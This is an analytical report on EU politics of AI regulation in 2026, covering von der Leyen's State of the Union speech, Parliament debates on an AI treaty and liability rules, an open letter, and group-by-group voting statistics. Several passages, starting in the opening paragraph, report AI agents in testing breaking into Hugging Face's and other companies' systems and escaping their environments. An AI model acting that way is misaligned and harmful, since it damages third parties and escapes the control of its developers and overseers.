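In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models and code. The EU then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had opposed obligations on AI models mainly on the grounds that the risks lie in how people apply AI. These incidents weakened that argument, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test does damage before any customer has chosen a use for it, and only the developer could have prevented it.

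Supporters of the AI Act felt vindicated after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could go rogue. Michael McNamara of Renew said that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario". LaCasse, in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*, relays the remark from Politico, along with Brando Benifei's demand that Europe now fully enforce the duties on systemic-risk models. McNamara is too confident, since it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

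On 16 September Commission president Ursula von der Leyen addressed the subject in her annual State of the Union speech to the Parliament. Her party, Germany's CDU, belongs to the European People's Party. She warned of agents escaping their environments and inserting malicious code, and of models that improve themselves. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

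Von der Leyen also called on Europe to help "pace the frontier". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the phrase to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier. Amodei wanted competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work on their premises, and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

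Von der Leyen proposed no new law on frontier models in her State of the Union speech, which came six weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine the companies that develop them. Her offer to those companies was modest. The Commission's list of initiatives from the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), includes a meeting with the main laboratories on how Europe can support their efforts, and further work with like-minded countries on evaluating models. Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no company.

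Campaigners noticed the gap between von der Leyen's warnings and her plans. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He praised her unusual directness but said her plans lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to deregulate.

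The speech may matter more for its remarks on European industry. In 2025 the Commission had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". In the speech, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. France had resisted the model duties largely to protect Mistral. If European companies do not need to compete at the frontier, those duties burden European industry much less. But her view does not bind France, and Mistral has already released a model above the compute threshold.

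Members of the Parliament were divided over the speech. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. This is a good objection to the idea that the EU could control how fast companies train models in California, but a weaker one to the AI Act, because American companies must follow the Act to sell their models to Europeans.

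### The debate of 22 October

Five weeks later the Parliament debated how to govern AI internationally. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports on seven of the members who spoke:

| Speaker | Group | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Geese | Greens | Companies' promises cannot replace rules |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens | A binding treaty that includes the United States and China |
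| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens | AI companies should pay for damage, like other manufacturers |
| Alex Agius Saliba | Socialists | A global forum with the United States and China, and a new attempt at liability rules |
| Michael McNamara | Renew | Talks with China and with "sometimes allies in the United States" |
| Axel Voss | European People's Party | International inspections and compulsory testing before release |
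| Arba Kokalari | European People's Party | Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules |

Soares quotes nobody from The Left or from the groups to the right of the European People's Party, so her article is evidence only of how the centre groups and the Greens argued.

International cooperation had broad support, and several speakers compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay, which von der Leyen had echoed. Geese also cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. Judging by the speech alone, her criticism of the Commission is fair, because helping companies slow down voluntarily leaves them in charge of the slowdown.

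Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, also rejected self-regulation. He wanted the EU to turn the AI Act into "global action" and criticised proposals to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. The governments had agreed their position on those proposals the day before.

### Voss and Kokalari

Voss and Kokalari had the sharpest disagreement within a group. Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The regime would include compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident notification, and liability.

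Part of this resembles Article 55 of the AI Act, but under that article providers test their own models and don't need approval before release. An inspectorate like the one Voss described would be stricter than anything in the Act.

Voss wanted a lighter law in 2023, but his views seem to have hardened since then, at least on the largest developers. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Uuk describes him as very critical of how the Commission enforces the Act, and says Voss thinks companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

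Kokalari, who had led the work on the Omnibus with McNamara, accused the Greens and the Socialists of living on "a completely different planet" for demanding more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Lagodinsky replied that agents were escaping their testing environments and getting better at hacking, and that this was a reason to strengthen the safeguards.

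The two positions in the European People's Party, opposition to new EU rules and support for global inspections, can be reconciled. Kokalari complains that European companies are losing ground, and an international regime would apply to their competitors as well. The positions would be harder to reconcile if the United States and China refused to join, because Europe would then have to decide whether to inspect alone.

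There was no vote, so it is impossible to tell from the debate how many of the group's members agree with each of them. Kokalari is probably closer to the group's general line. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), another report on the debate, summarises the centre-right position as less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner and also from the European People's Party, had said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin the week before that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

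Kokalari and Virkkunen both argued against new rules, but their argument depends on the AI Act being sufficient. Anyone who makes that argument will find it harder to propose removing the Act's duties for the most dangerous models.

### An AI treaty modelled on arms control

Lagodinsky wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those for arms control. He proposed building it on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative of 2023 that produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. His treaty would make the rules binding and include the United States and China. Both changes would be difficult because China is not in the G7 and the countries that accepted the Hiroshima code accepted it as a voluntary one.

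Verification would be another problem. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, but AI inspectors would have to find out how much computing power a company had used and what its models could do. A company can also copy a model's weights far more easily than a state can move a reactor.

On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution supporting the same general idea. Its constitutional affairs committee had approved the text in early October. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the plenary passed it by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions.

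The resolution calls on the EU to lead efforts towards an international agreement, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that could affect security and society worldwide. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports a condition that probably helped the resolution pass: safeguards must not unnecessarily hamper innovation or competitiveness. Kokalari and Geese could both accept this condition because it does not specify which safeguards would do so.

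The treaty passage was a small part of the text, which was mainly about how AI affects democracy and the EU's own institutions. It also asked for:

- human oversight of AI in the EU institutions, and no purely automated political decisions;
- priority for European AI tools, particularly in those institutions;
- a reform of European electoral law;
- new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as protection of a person's likeness;
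- an AI observatory in the Parliament, at no extra cost, to help committees evaluate AI laws.

The call for "strategic autonomy" across the AI value chain fits awkwardly with the nuclear comparison. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. A close equivalent for AI would favour the countries that already have frontier developers, mainly the United States and China. The resolution's supporters do not seem to have intended this parallel and more likely had inspections and shared limits in mind.

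The published reports do not break down the November vote by group. Support was 50 votes lower than in the March vote on the convention, and opposition was 32 higher. In March the European People's Party, the Socialists and Renew had 395 members between them, including those who were absent. Assuming these numbers had hardly changed by November, at least about ten of the 405 votes in favour must have come from other groups, even if every member of these three voted in favour. The Greens are the most likely source. The 133 opponents may have come mostly from the nationalist right, as in March, but that is a guess.

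The prospects for any treaty depend mainly on the United States. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. But Congress cannot join a treaty without the president, and the EU has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump.

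### Whether to revive the AI Liability Directive

The most concrete dispute of the autumn was about compensation. In 2022 the Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc. Voss had led the Parliament's work on the directive.

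The directive would have helped claimants prove their claims by letting courts order a company to disclose information about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault led to what the system did, unless the company proved otherwise.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into a small European firm's servers and causes €2 million of damage. The firm has three possible routes:

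1. **The AI Act.** The Commission could fine the developer if it broke its duties, but the fine would not compensate the firm.
2. **The revised Product Liability Directive.** National laws must apply it from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, and an agent still in testing may not count as a product on the market.
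3. **National negligence law.** The firm would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the break-in. Most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers.

Benifei made the first point in an interview with Tech Policy Press, which Soares cites. He added that fault and causation are even harder to prove when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. In the October debate, Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, saying that nobody would call the charger innovative and everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump.

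Sam Altman has suggested a similar liability framework, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. He raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His interest makes it harder to dismiss liability as a left-wing demand, though a framework that OpenAI helped to design might be less strict than the one van Sparrentak has in mind.

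Opponents had two main arguments. Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a complete set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", and did not expect an agreement soon. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which cover some aspects of liability.

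Kokalari's argument is a reasonable case for waiting, since nobody knows yet how well the new product liability rules will work. But it is a weak answer to the firm in the example, because the AI Act does not entitle a victim to damages, however complete its rules are. If Síkela is right about feasibility, a majority in the Parliament would not be enough to revive the directive, because national governments are the main obstacle.

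Reviving the old text might not help the firm much either. The Commission wrote it before the AI Act had any duties for general-purpose models, and its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems. Van Sparrentak therefore wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, which would require a new law.

A majority in the Parliament would need votes from the centre-right. On the March figures, the Socialists, the Greens and The Left held 234 of 718 seats, and Renew's 76 would have brought them only to 310. This makes Voss's support for liability more important. He included liability requirements in his proposal, although Stanciuc presents the dispute as Socialists and Greens against the centre-right. Uuk also lists Voss with van Sparrentak and Benifei among the members who think the incidents have exposed gaps in the law.

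### The open letter to the European Council

In November another group asked for better use of the existing law in a letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. The letter came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety. Two members of the Parliament joined them: Reinier van Lanschot of the pan-European party Volt, who sits with the Greens, and Lukas Sieper, who was elected for the small German Party of Progress. Researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also supported the letter.

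Uuk summarises its argument. The signatories wrote that systemic risk had changed radically during the year. The latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks, and AI systems had attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. The letter made three demands:

- The Commission should enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice fully. If its requests for information are not enough, it should go on to evaluate models, fine providers and remove models from the market.
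- The EU should build the capacity to check what providers say about their models, such as how much computing power they used and how the models performed in tests.
- The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The second demand addresses a weakness in the Act. Providers report their own computing power and choose many of the tests. Without staff who can repeat a test or independently estimate the computing power used in a training run, the AI Office has to trust much of what it receives. The letter also argued that these measures would benefit European companies, which is plausible for firms that buy models but less certain for those that build them.

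The letter is weak evidence of political support. Only two of about 720 members appear as backers, and neither is among the three large centre groups' leading negotiators on AI. It is also addressed to leaders who do not enforce the Act, although they can influence the AI Office's budget and the Commission's priorities.

### Which of these acts bind anyone

Only the convention can create legal obligations. The EU needed the Parliament's consent to join, and the Council takes the final decision. Once the EU has joined and enough states have ratified the convention to bring it into force, EU institutions and member states must comply with it, and new EU laws must be compatible with it. The convention contains no duties specific to general-purpose models, so the EU could probably repeal Article 55 without breaching the convention, as long as other rules still dealt with risks to human rights.

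The November resolution is not binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes. The Parliament has a somewhat stronger instrument, a formal request that the Commission propose a law. This requires a majority of all its members, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The resolution's 405 votes would have been enough, but the procedure number that EUbusiness gives marks it as an ordinary own-initiative report.

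The State of the Union speech, the October debate and the open letter have no legal force either. The AI Act still sets the duties that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral must meet for their models.

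## Comparing the votes by party family

Three final votes allow a comparison by political group: the AI Act in March 2024, the Council of Europe's AI convention in March 2026 and the AI Omnibus in June 2026. Only the AI Act created duties for general-purpose AI models. The convention contains none, and the Omnibus left the Act's duties unchanged, so the comparison is better evidence of the groups' views on AI regulation in general than of their views on Article 55 of the Act.

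Each cell gives the percentages of a group's voting members who voted for, voted against and abstained, in that order. The figures come from the HowTheyVote.eu pages on the AI Act, the convention and the Omnibus. Some cells do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Convention, March 2026 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14 / 72 / 14 | 98 / 0 / 2 | 20 / 76 / 5 |
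| Greens/European Free Alliance | 91 / 9 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99 / 0 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 3 / 9 |
| Renew Europe | 90 / 2 / 8 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| European People's Party | 97 / 1 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 0 / 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64 / 14 / 22 | 4 / 14 / 82 | 17 / 0 / 83 |
| Identity and Democracy | 77 / 2 / 21 | – | – |
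| Patriots for Europe | – | 0 / 89 / 11 | 26 / 8 / 66 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | – | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Whole Parliament | 85 / 7 / 8 | 72 / 16 / 12 | 65 / 9 / 27 |

The Greens, the Socialists, Renew and the European People's Party mostly voted in favour in all three votes. They have also worked together on other digital issues. In June 2025 they replaced a report on technological sovereignty by Sarah Knafo, a French member of Europe of Sovereign Nations, with their own text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty*.

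On all three AI texts, the European People's Party voted more like the Greens than like the European Conservatives and Reformists. *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament* (Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas, 2026) compared 221 roll calls from the first year after the 2024 election and found the European People's Party somewhat closer to the Conservatives and Reformists. On its scale, where 0 means that two groups always vote alike and 10 that they always vote in opposite ways, the party was 3.0 away from the Conservatives and Reformists and 3.45 away from the Greens.

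Support fell most among parties on the right, and the new groups formed after the 2024 election do not explain the drop. National Rally, Lega, Fidesz and Vox, which now all belong to Patriots for Europe, cast 40 votes for the AI Act in 2024 and none against, with six abstentions. They hold more than 50 seats today, but only 20 members of the entire Patriots group voted for the Omnibus.

The right-wing groups do not reject every EU text on AI, though. In May 2026 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on AI and trade that stressed that AI could cut costs for exporters. HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* shows that 89 percent of the Conservatives and Reformists and 66 percent of the Patriots voted in favour, but only 7 percent of The Left. Ten weeks earlier, almost all of The Left had voted for the convention,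 while hardly anyone in the two right-wing groups had.

### Why a vote against is ambiguous

A member voting on a finished text chooses between that text and whatever happens if it fails. Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 (no AI law) to 10, and give the original AI Act a 7 and the version amended by the Omnibus a 6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why similar votes can have opposite reasons.

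If the existing law scores 7 for strictness and the Omnibus scores 6, a member of The Left who wants a 10 should vote against the Omnibus, as three quarters of the group's voting members did. A member of the Conservatives and Reformists who wants a 3 should vote in favour, but most of that group abstained. This did not put the law at risk, because it did not need their votes. After the debate, Piotr Müller complained that the law still placed "too much emphasis on compliance and control", according to the ECR Group.

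The 2024 vote does not fit the scale either. The alternative to the AI Act was no law at all, so a member who wanted the strictest rules, a 10 on the scale, should have voted in favour. Most of The Left voted against, largely because the Act allowed some police uses of facial recognition. A single scale of strictness cannot represent a member who wants stricter rules for companies but rejects a law that gives the police more freedom.

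Pisonero Hernández reports that in June 2026 most of the votes against came from The Left, which saw no need to reopen the AI Act, and most of the abstentions came from the right, which wanted more simplification. The combined total of votes against and abstentions is therefore not a measure of opposition to AI regulation.

Left-wing and right-wing groups also oppose the same text for different reasons in other policy areas. EUmatrix, which tracks voting in the EU institutions, describes a resolution on housing that passed by 367 votes to 166, with 84 abstentions. The Greens and The Left opposed it because it did too little for tenants and homeless people, while the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations opposed it from the right.

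### How united each group was

Political scientists often measure a group's unity with the agreement index of Hix, Noury and Roland (2005), in *Power to the Parties*, a study of votes in the Parliament from 1979 to 2001. Take the largest of the group's three totals (for, against or abstained), subtract half of its remaining votes, and divide by all its votes:

Agreement index = (largest total − ½ × remaining votes) ÷ all votes

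The index is 1 if everyone votes the same way and 0 if the group splits evenly three ways. A group that splits evenly between two options scores 0.25. In March 2024 the Conservatives and Reformists cast 38 votes in favour and 21 others:

(38 − ½ × 21) ÷ 59 = 0.47

In June 2026, 62 of them abstained and 13 voted in favour:

(62 − ½ × 13) ÷ 75 = 0.74

The European People's Party cast 167 votes in favour that day and had one abstention:

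(167 − ½ × 1) ÷ 168 = 0.99

| Group | March 2024 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Renew Europe | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| European People's Party | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.66 | – | – |
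| Patriots for Europe | – | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A high score means that a group's members voted the same way, whether for, against or abstaining. The Conservatives and Reformists were more united in abstaining on the Omnibus than they had been in supporting the AI Act. Europe of Sovereign Nations scored 1.00 twice in 2026, once when its members voted against and once when they abstained.

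The index also treats abstaining and voting against as equally far from voting in favour. Renew would still have scored 0.76 in June 2026 if its 11 abstainers had voted against the law, though that would have been a much more serious split.

A party family can vote together without agreeing on the substance. Four months after the European People's Party voted almost unanimously for the Omnibus, one of its MEPs, Axel Voss, was asking for compulsory tests of AI systems before release, while another, Arba Kokalari, was criticising demands for more regulation.

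Some of the centre's unity probably comes from how the Parliament makes laws. In *The impact of informalisation*, Bressanelli et al. (2015) found that groups in the centre, but not elsewhere, were more united on early agreements, which are laws that negotiators settle with the Council before the Parliament's first formal vote or soon after it. Bressanelli et al. expected leaders to enforce discipline because a failed deal would damage the group's reputation and waste months of negotiation. The AI Act and the Omnibus were both early agreements, so members of the centre groups had reasons unrelated to AI to vote for them.

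The index is more useful for judging whether a group's members will vote as its leaders promised. Papakostas and colleagues found that the Socialists were the most united group across all subjects, and that the European People's Party and Renew were also highly united. The Patriots and the European Conservatives and Reformists were the most divided. The AI votes broadly match this ranking.

### Left against right, or attitude to the EU

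For most of the Parliament's history, the left-right divide best predicted how members voted. Since 2014, attitudes to European integration have become at least as important, according to earlier research that Papakostas and colleagues review.

A study of votes in 2024 and 2025 compared how far apart political groups were in their votes with how far apart they were on European integration and on the left-right scale. The positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists score parties on both. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Differences in voting correlated at 0.82 with differences on European integration, but only at 0.56 with differences on the left-right scale. Only 10 of the 221 votes were about technology.

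The same survey scores can be compared with the share of each group that voted for the AI texts of 2026:

| Vote | Correlation with being right-wing | Correlation with being pro-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, March 2026 | −0.84 | 0.91 |
| Trade resolution, May 2026 | −0.08 | 0.69 |
| Omnibus, June 2026 | −0.42 | 0.94 |

Attitude to the EU fits all three votes better than left-right position does, especially the Omnibus vote, where the groups that withheld support sit at both ends of the left-right scale. But these correlations rest on only eight groups. Four are strongly pro-EU and have almost identical scores, so any other trait those four share would fit about as well. For example, they negotiate most of the Parliament's compromises and then have to defend them.

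The March 2024 vote is the main evidence against the explanation based on attitudes to the EU. The AI Act gave the Commission new powers over companies, yet 77 percent of Identity and Democracy's voting members supported it. The Left, which is less hostile to the EU than the nationalist groups, gave it the least support. Attitudes to the EU therefore explain the 2026 votes much better than they explain the 2024 vote, which created the obligations on general-purpose models.

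### Research on digital policy

Tyler's *Political Conflict around Digital Regulation in the European Parliament* examines votes on five major digital laws from 2019 to 2024, including the AI Act. It finds that the European People's Party and the Socialists dominated, as they do on other subjects. More surprisingly, the Conservatives and Reformists and Identity and Democracy were "moderate" and often voted with the centre and the left, out of concern for freedom of speech. Most of the conflict came from Renew and the European People's Party, which favoured free markets.

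This helps explain why so many nationalists supported the AI Act, but the alliance may not have lasted. A party that suspects Brussels of censoring platforms has less reason to trust the AI Office. Agence Europe's *Between accusations of censorship and strategic autonomy, European Parliament is divided* reports that by October 2025 the left and right were clashing over freedom of expression and foreign interference in a debate on digital law.

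*What Is the Structure of Political Contestation on Digital Policy in Europe?* studies two EU laws on online platforms and casts more doubt on the idea that digital policy follows the usual divides. It finds that the left-right divide played only a limited role, and that progressive members sometimes sided with the far right against the European People's Party. It proposes a different divide, between "techno-solutionist" and "techno-pluralist" views. This divide could be useful for studying AI policy, since members who distrust large technology companies sit at both ends of the chamber. However, majorities of The Left and the nationalist groups never supported the same text in the three AI votes.

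Heermann (2024), in *Civil liberties or economic freedom?*, looked further back, at 553 votes on internet policy between 1999 and 2014. He estimated each member's position from these votes and found that their party's views on civil liberties explained it best. In the last of the three parliamentary terms, a one-point difference between parties on civil liberties and policing moved members' estimated positions almost twice as far as a one-point difference on deregulation.

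Heermann's results fit the disputes over facial recognition in 2023 and 2024. They are harder to apply to the obligations on general-purpose models, which mostly cover what companies must document and test. His findings suggest that the liberals will side with the Socialists if members see these obligations as protection against discrimination and manipulation, but are more likely to side with the European People's Party if members see them mainly as a cost to business. In the term that ended in 2014, the liberals joined the Socialists against the European People's Party in 78 votes and joined the European People's Party against the Socialists in only 21, but most of those votes concerned copyright, privacy and telecommunications.

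No final vote on AI has split the Socialists from the European People's Party, so this prediction remains untested for the model duties.

### Government against opposition

The European Parliament has no permanent governing coalition, unlike most national parliaments, where governing parties vote for the government's bills and the opposition votes against them. Heermann found that, after accounting for party ideology, belonging to a national government had only a small effect on a party's position on the main dimension of internet policy in the 2009–2014 term.

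The AI votes only occasionally support this explanation. In 2024, National Rally backed the AI Act while in opposition. In June 2026, the Conservatives and Reformists mostly abstained on the Omnibus, although Brothers of Italy, one of their largest parties, leads the Italian government and has a European commissioner.

Czechia is a better example for the theory. ANO, a member of the Patriots, has led the Czech government since December 2025. In the June vote, 17 of the 19 Czech members who took part supported the Omnibus. ANO holds seven of Czechia's 21 seats, so at least three of its members must have voted in favour while most of their group abstained. This is still weak evidence, because Papakostas and colleagues found that ANO often voted differently from the Patriots even before it entered government.

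### National industry

National industrial interests do not seem to have decided how members of the Parliament voted on the AI Act in 2024. The governments of France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for models a few months earlier, but 89 percent of the French and Italian members who voted supported the Act, compared with 79 percent of the Spanish, whose government had promoted the two-tier compromise. Support among German members was lower, at 72 percent, but the abstentions came from parties with very different complaints.

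The French vote on the Omnibus in June 2026 needs a national explanation. If each French member had voted like the average member of their group, about half would have supported it, but only 10 percent of those voting did. The same calculation predicts about half for Italy, and half of the Italians did support it. For the March vote on the convention, group averages predict 57 percent support among French members, close to the actual 62 percent.

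French members voted differently on the Omnibus, but not in every AI vote. Industry interests are one possible reason, though the Omnibus delayed some obligations for French AI companies, so a delegation that wanted to help them had good reason to accept it.

National industry explains more in the Council, where ministers answer to companies at home and can bargain over one chapter of a law.

### What each party family supports

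The Greens are the clearest supporters of binding obligations on general-purpose AI models. Their negotiators have asked for tests on every model, regardless of size, and argue that companies' promises cannot replace rules. We can be fairly sure of their position because they have stated it consistently since 2023, in both negotiations and speeches. The main doubt is how they behave in government, since the German Greens belonged to the coalition that asked for voluntary codes in 2023.

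The Socialists also support the duties, mainly to protect fundamental rights and make large companies accountable. They helped write the rules, demanded a stricter Code of Practice and now want liability rules. The evidence of their support is nearly as strong as for the Greens, and the Socialists' unity makes them a more dependable source of votes. The main exception is again the SPD in the German government.

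Renew supports the duties but wants them to be light. Svenja Hahn has argued for dividing responsibilities clearly between model developers and the companies that use their models, and she joined the protest against weakening the Code. Michael McNamara defends the AI Act as a safeguard against dangerous agents. But the group thought the Omnibus simplified too little, and its French and German parties have repeatedly worried about burdens on business. Renew would probably defend the principle of binding duties, but its support for each requirement is less certain.

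The European People's Party accepts the duties on general-purpose AI models, and neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus would have passed so easily without it. Its members have defended the duties as basic transparency and, more recently, as a reason Europe needs no further AI laws. Voss and Kokalari disagree about whether to go further. The group has also voted with the groups to its right to loosen other rules, as in November 2025 on companies' sustainability obligations. Its support for the current duties is therefore likely but conditional.

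The Left probably favours strict duties on companies such as Google and OpenAI, because it accuses the EU of being too lenient with them. The evidence is indirect, since the group's speakers have mostly discussed surveillance, borders and workers' rights. The Left would probably oppose weakening Article 55 if there were a separate vote on it. Its votes on entire laws are much harder to predict.

The European Conservatives and Reformists have no clear position on binding obligations for general-purpose AI models. Kosma Złotowski negotiated the AI Act and signed the 2023 letter on powerful AI, and most of the group's Polish and Italian members voted for the law. Since then the group has concentrated on cutting costs for companies and limiting the Commission's powers. In the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, Müller said his group had helped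 change the positions of parts of the European People's Party and Renew on migration, and would now work on economic policy. The group would probably support reducing the obligations, especially for European companies, but it has not formally proposed abolishing them.

Patriots for Europe are even harder to assess. National Rally wanted European competitors to the American technology companies. The group could keep the duties out of hostility to OpenAI, or loosen them in the hope of fostering a European rival. None of its known amendments shows which it would prefer.

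Europe of Sovereign Nations is unlikely to support any EU law that gives the Commission more control over AI. Alternative for Germany, its largest party, abstained on the AI Act in 2024, and the whole group voted against the convention in 2026. Its members say they fear state surveillance and prefer national rules, but they have said very little about testing AI models, so there is much more evidence that they oppose EU power than that they oppose the duties themselves.

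## How likely the duties are to survive later revisions

No political group appears to have formally proposed abolishing the duties on general-purpose AI models. But the European People's Party can now pass laws either with the centre or with the groups to its right, so their survival depends heavily on which partners it chooses. It also depends on the Commission, which can weaken the duties without Parliament passing a new law.

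### Why the European People's Party decides

HowTheyVote.eu's record of the June 2026 vote on the AI Omnibus includes members who did not vote, so it shows the size of each group. The European People's Party had 184 members, the Socialists 136, Patriots for Europe 85, the European Conservatives and Reformists 81, Renew 77, the Greens 53, The Left 45 and Europe of Sovereign Nations 27. Another 30 members belonged to no group. The total was 718, so a majority of all members is 360.

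| Combination | Members | Compared with 360 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party, Socialists, Renew | 397 | 37 more |
| European People's Party and all three groups to its right | 377 | 17 more |
| The same without Europe of Sovereign Nations | 350 | 10 fewer |
| Socialists, Renew, Greens, The Left | 311 | 49 fewer |
| The three groups to the right of the European People's Party | 193 | 167 fewer |

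A proposal to cut the duties would pass by 377 votes to 311 if the European People's Party supported it. If the party abstained, the proposal would fail by 311 to 193, so the party could keep the duties in place without voting against the cut. These counts assume that every member attends, every group votes together, and the members without a group split evenly.

The duties could also survive if enough of the party's own members voted against the cut. If 34 of its 184 members joined the left and the liberals, the cut would fail by 345 to 343. Axel Voss, who wants compulsory testing of AI systems, would have to persuade 33 colleagues, fewer than one in five. The Socialists and Renew, which often splits, would also have to stay united.

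The European People's Party does not strictly need Europe of Sovereign Nations' votes either. If that group abstained, the other three groups' 350 votes would still beat the opposition's 311, even if all 30 members without a group joined it.

### First and second reading

Most EU laws are adopted at first reading, where the Parliament adopts amendments and its position by a majority of the votes cast. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the AI Omnibus this way, after agreeing the text with the national governments.

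If the Parliament and the Council cannot agree, the Council adopts its own position and the law goes to a second reading. The Parliament can then amend or reject that position only with a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the amendment or rejection. If the Parliament does neither within three months, or four with an extension, the Council's text becomes law.

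The second reading therefore favours whichever side the Council supports. If the Council wanted to keep Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, the right-wing majority would need 360 of its 377 members to turn up and vote together to cut it. If the Council wanted to cut the article, its defenders would need 49 votes on top of their own 311 to keep it.

When the Commission opposes an amendment from the Parliament, the Council can accept it only unanimously, except in the conciliation talks that follow a failed second reading. Outside those talks, a single government could block an amendment that weakened Article 55, but only if the Commission was still committed enough to the duties to oppose it.

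### How often the right majority has formed

The centre still wins most votes. *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimates that the centre majority holds in around 85 percent of plenary votes. EUmatrix's *Plenary Monitor*, with figures from before the summer of 2026, finds that since the term began the European People's Party and the Socialists have outvoted the Patriots in 56.6 percent of roll calls, while the European People's Party and the Patriots have outvoted the Socialists in 14.7 percent.

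These percentages are a poor guide to any particular law, because they give every roll call the same weight. A single non-binding resolution on housing accounted for 154 of them. The right majority has formed less often than the centre majority, but on some of the most important laws of the term:

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Looser sustainability rules for companies, November 2025 | 382 | 249 |
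| Return Regulation on deporting migrants, June 2026 | 418 | 218 |
| Three-year delay to methane rules, October 2026 | 341 | 225 |
| Faster environmental assessments, 25 November 2026 | 367 | 268 |
| Two-year delay to methane rules, as agreed with the governments, November 2026 | 341 | 224 |

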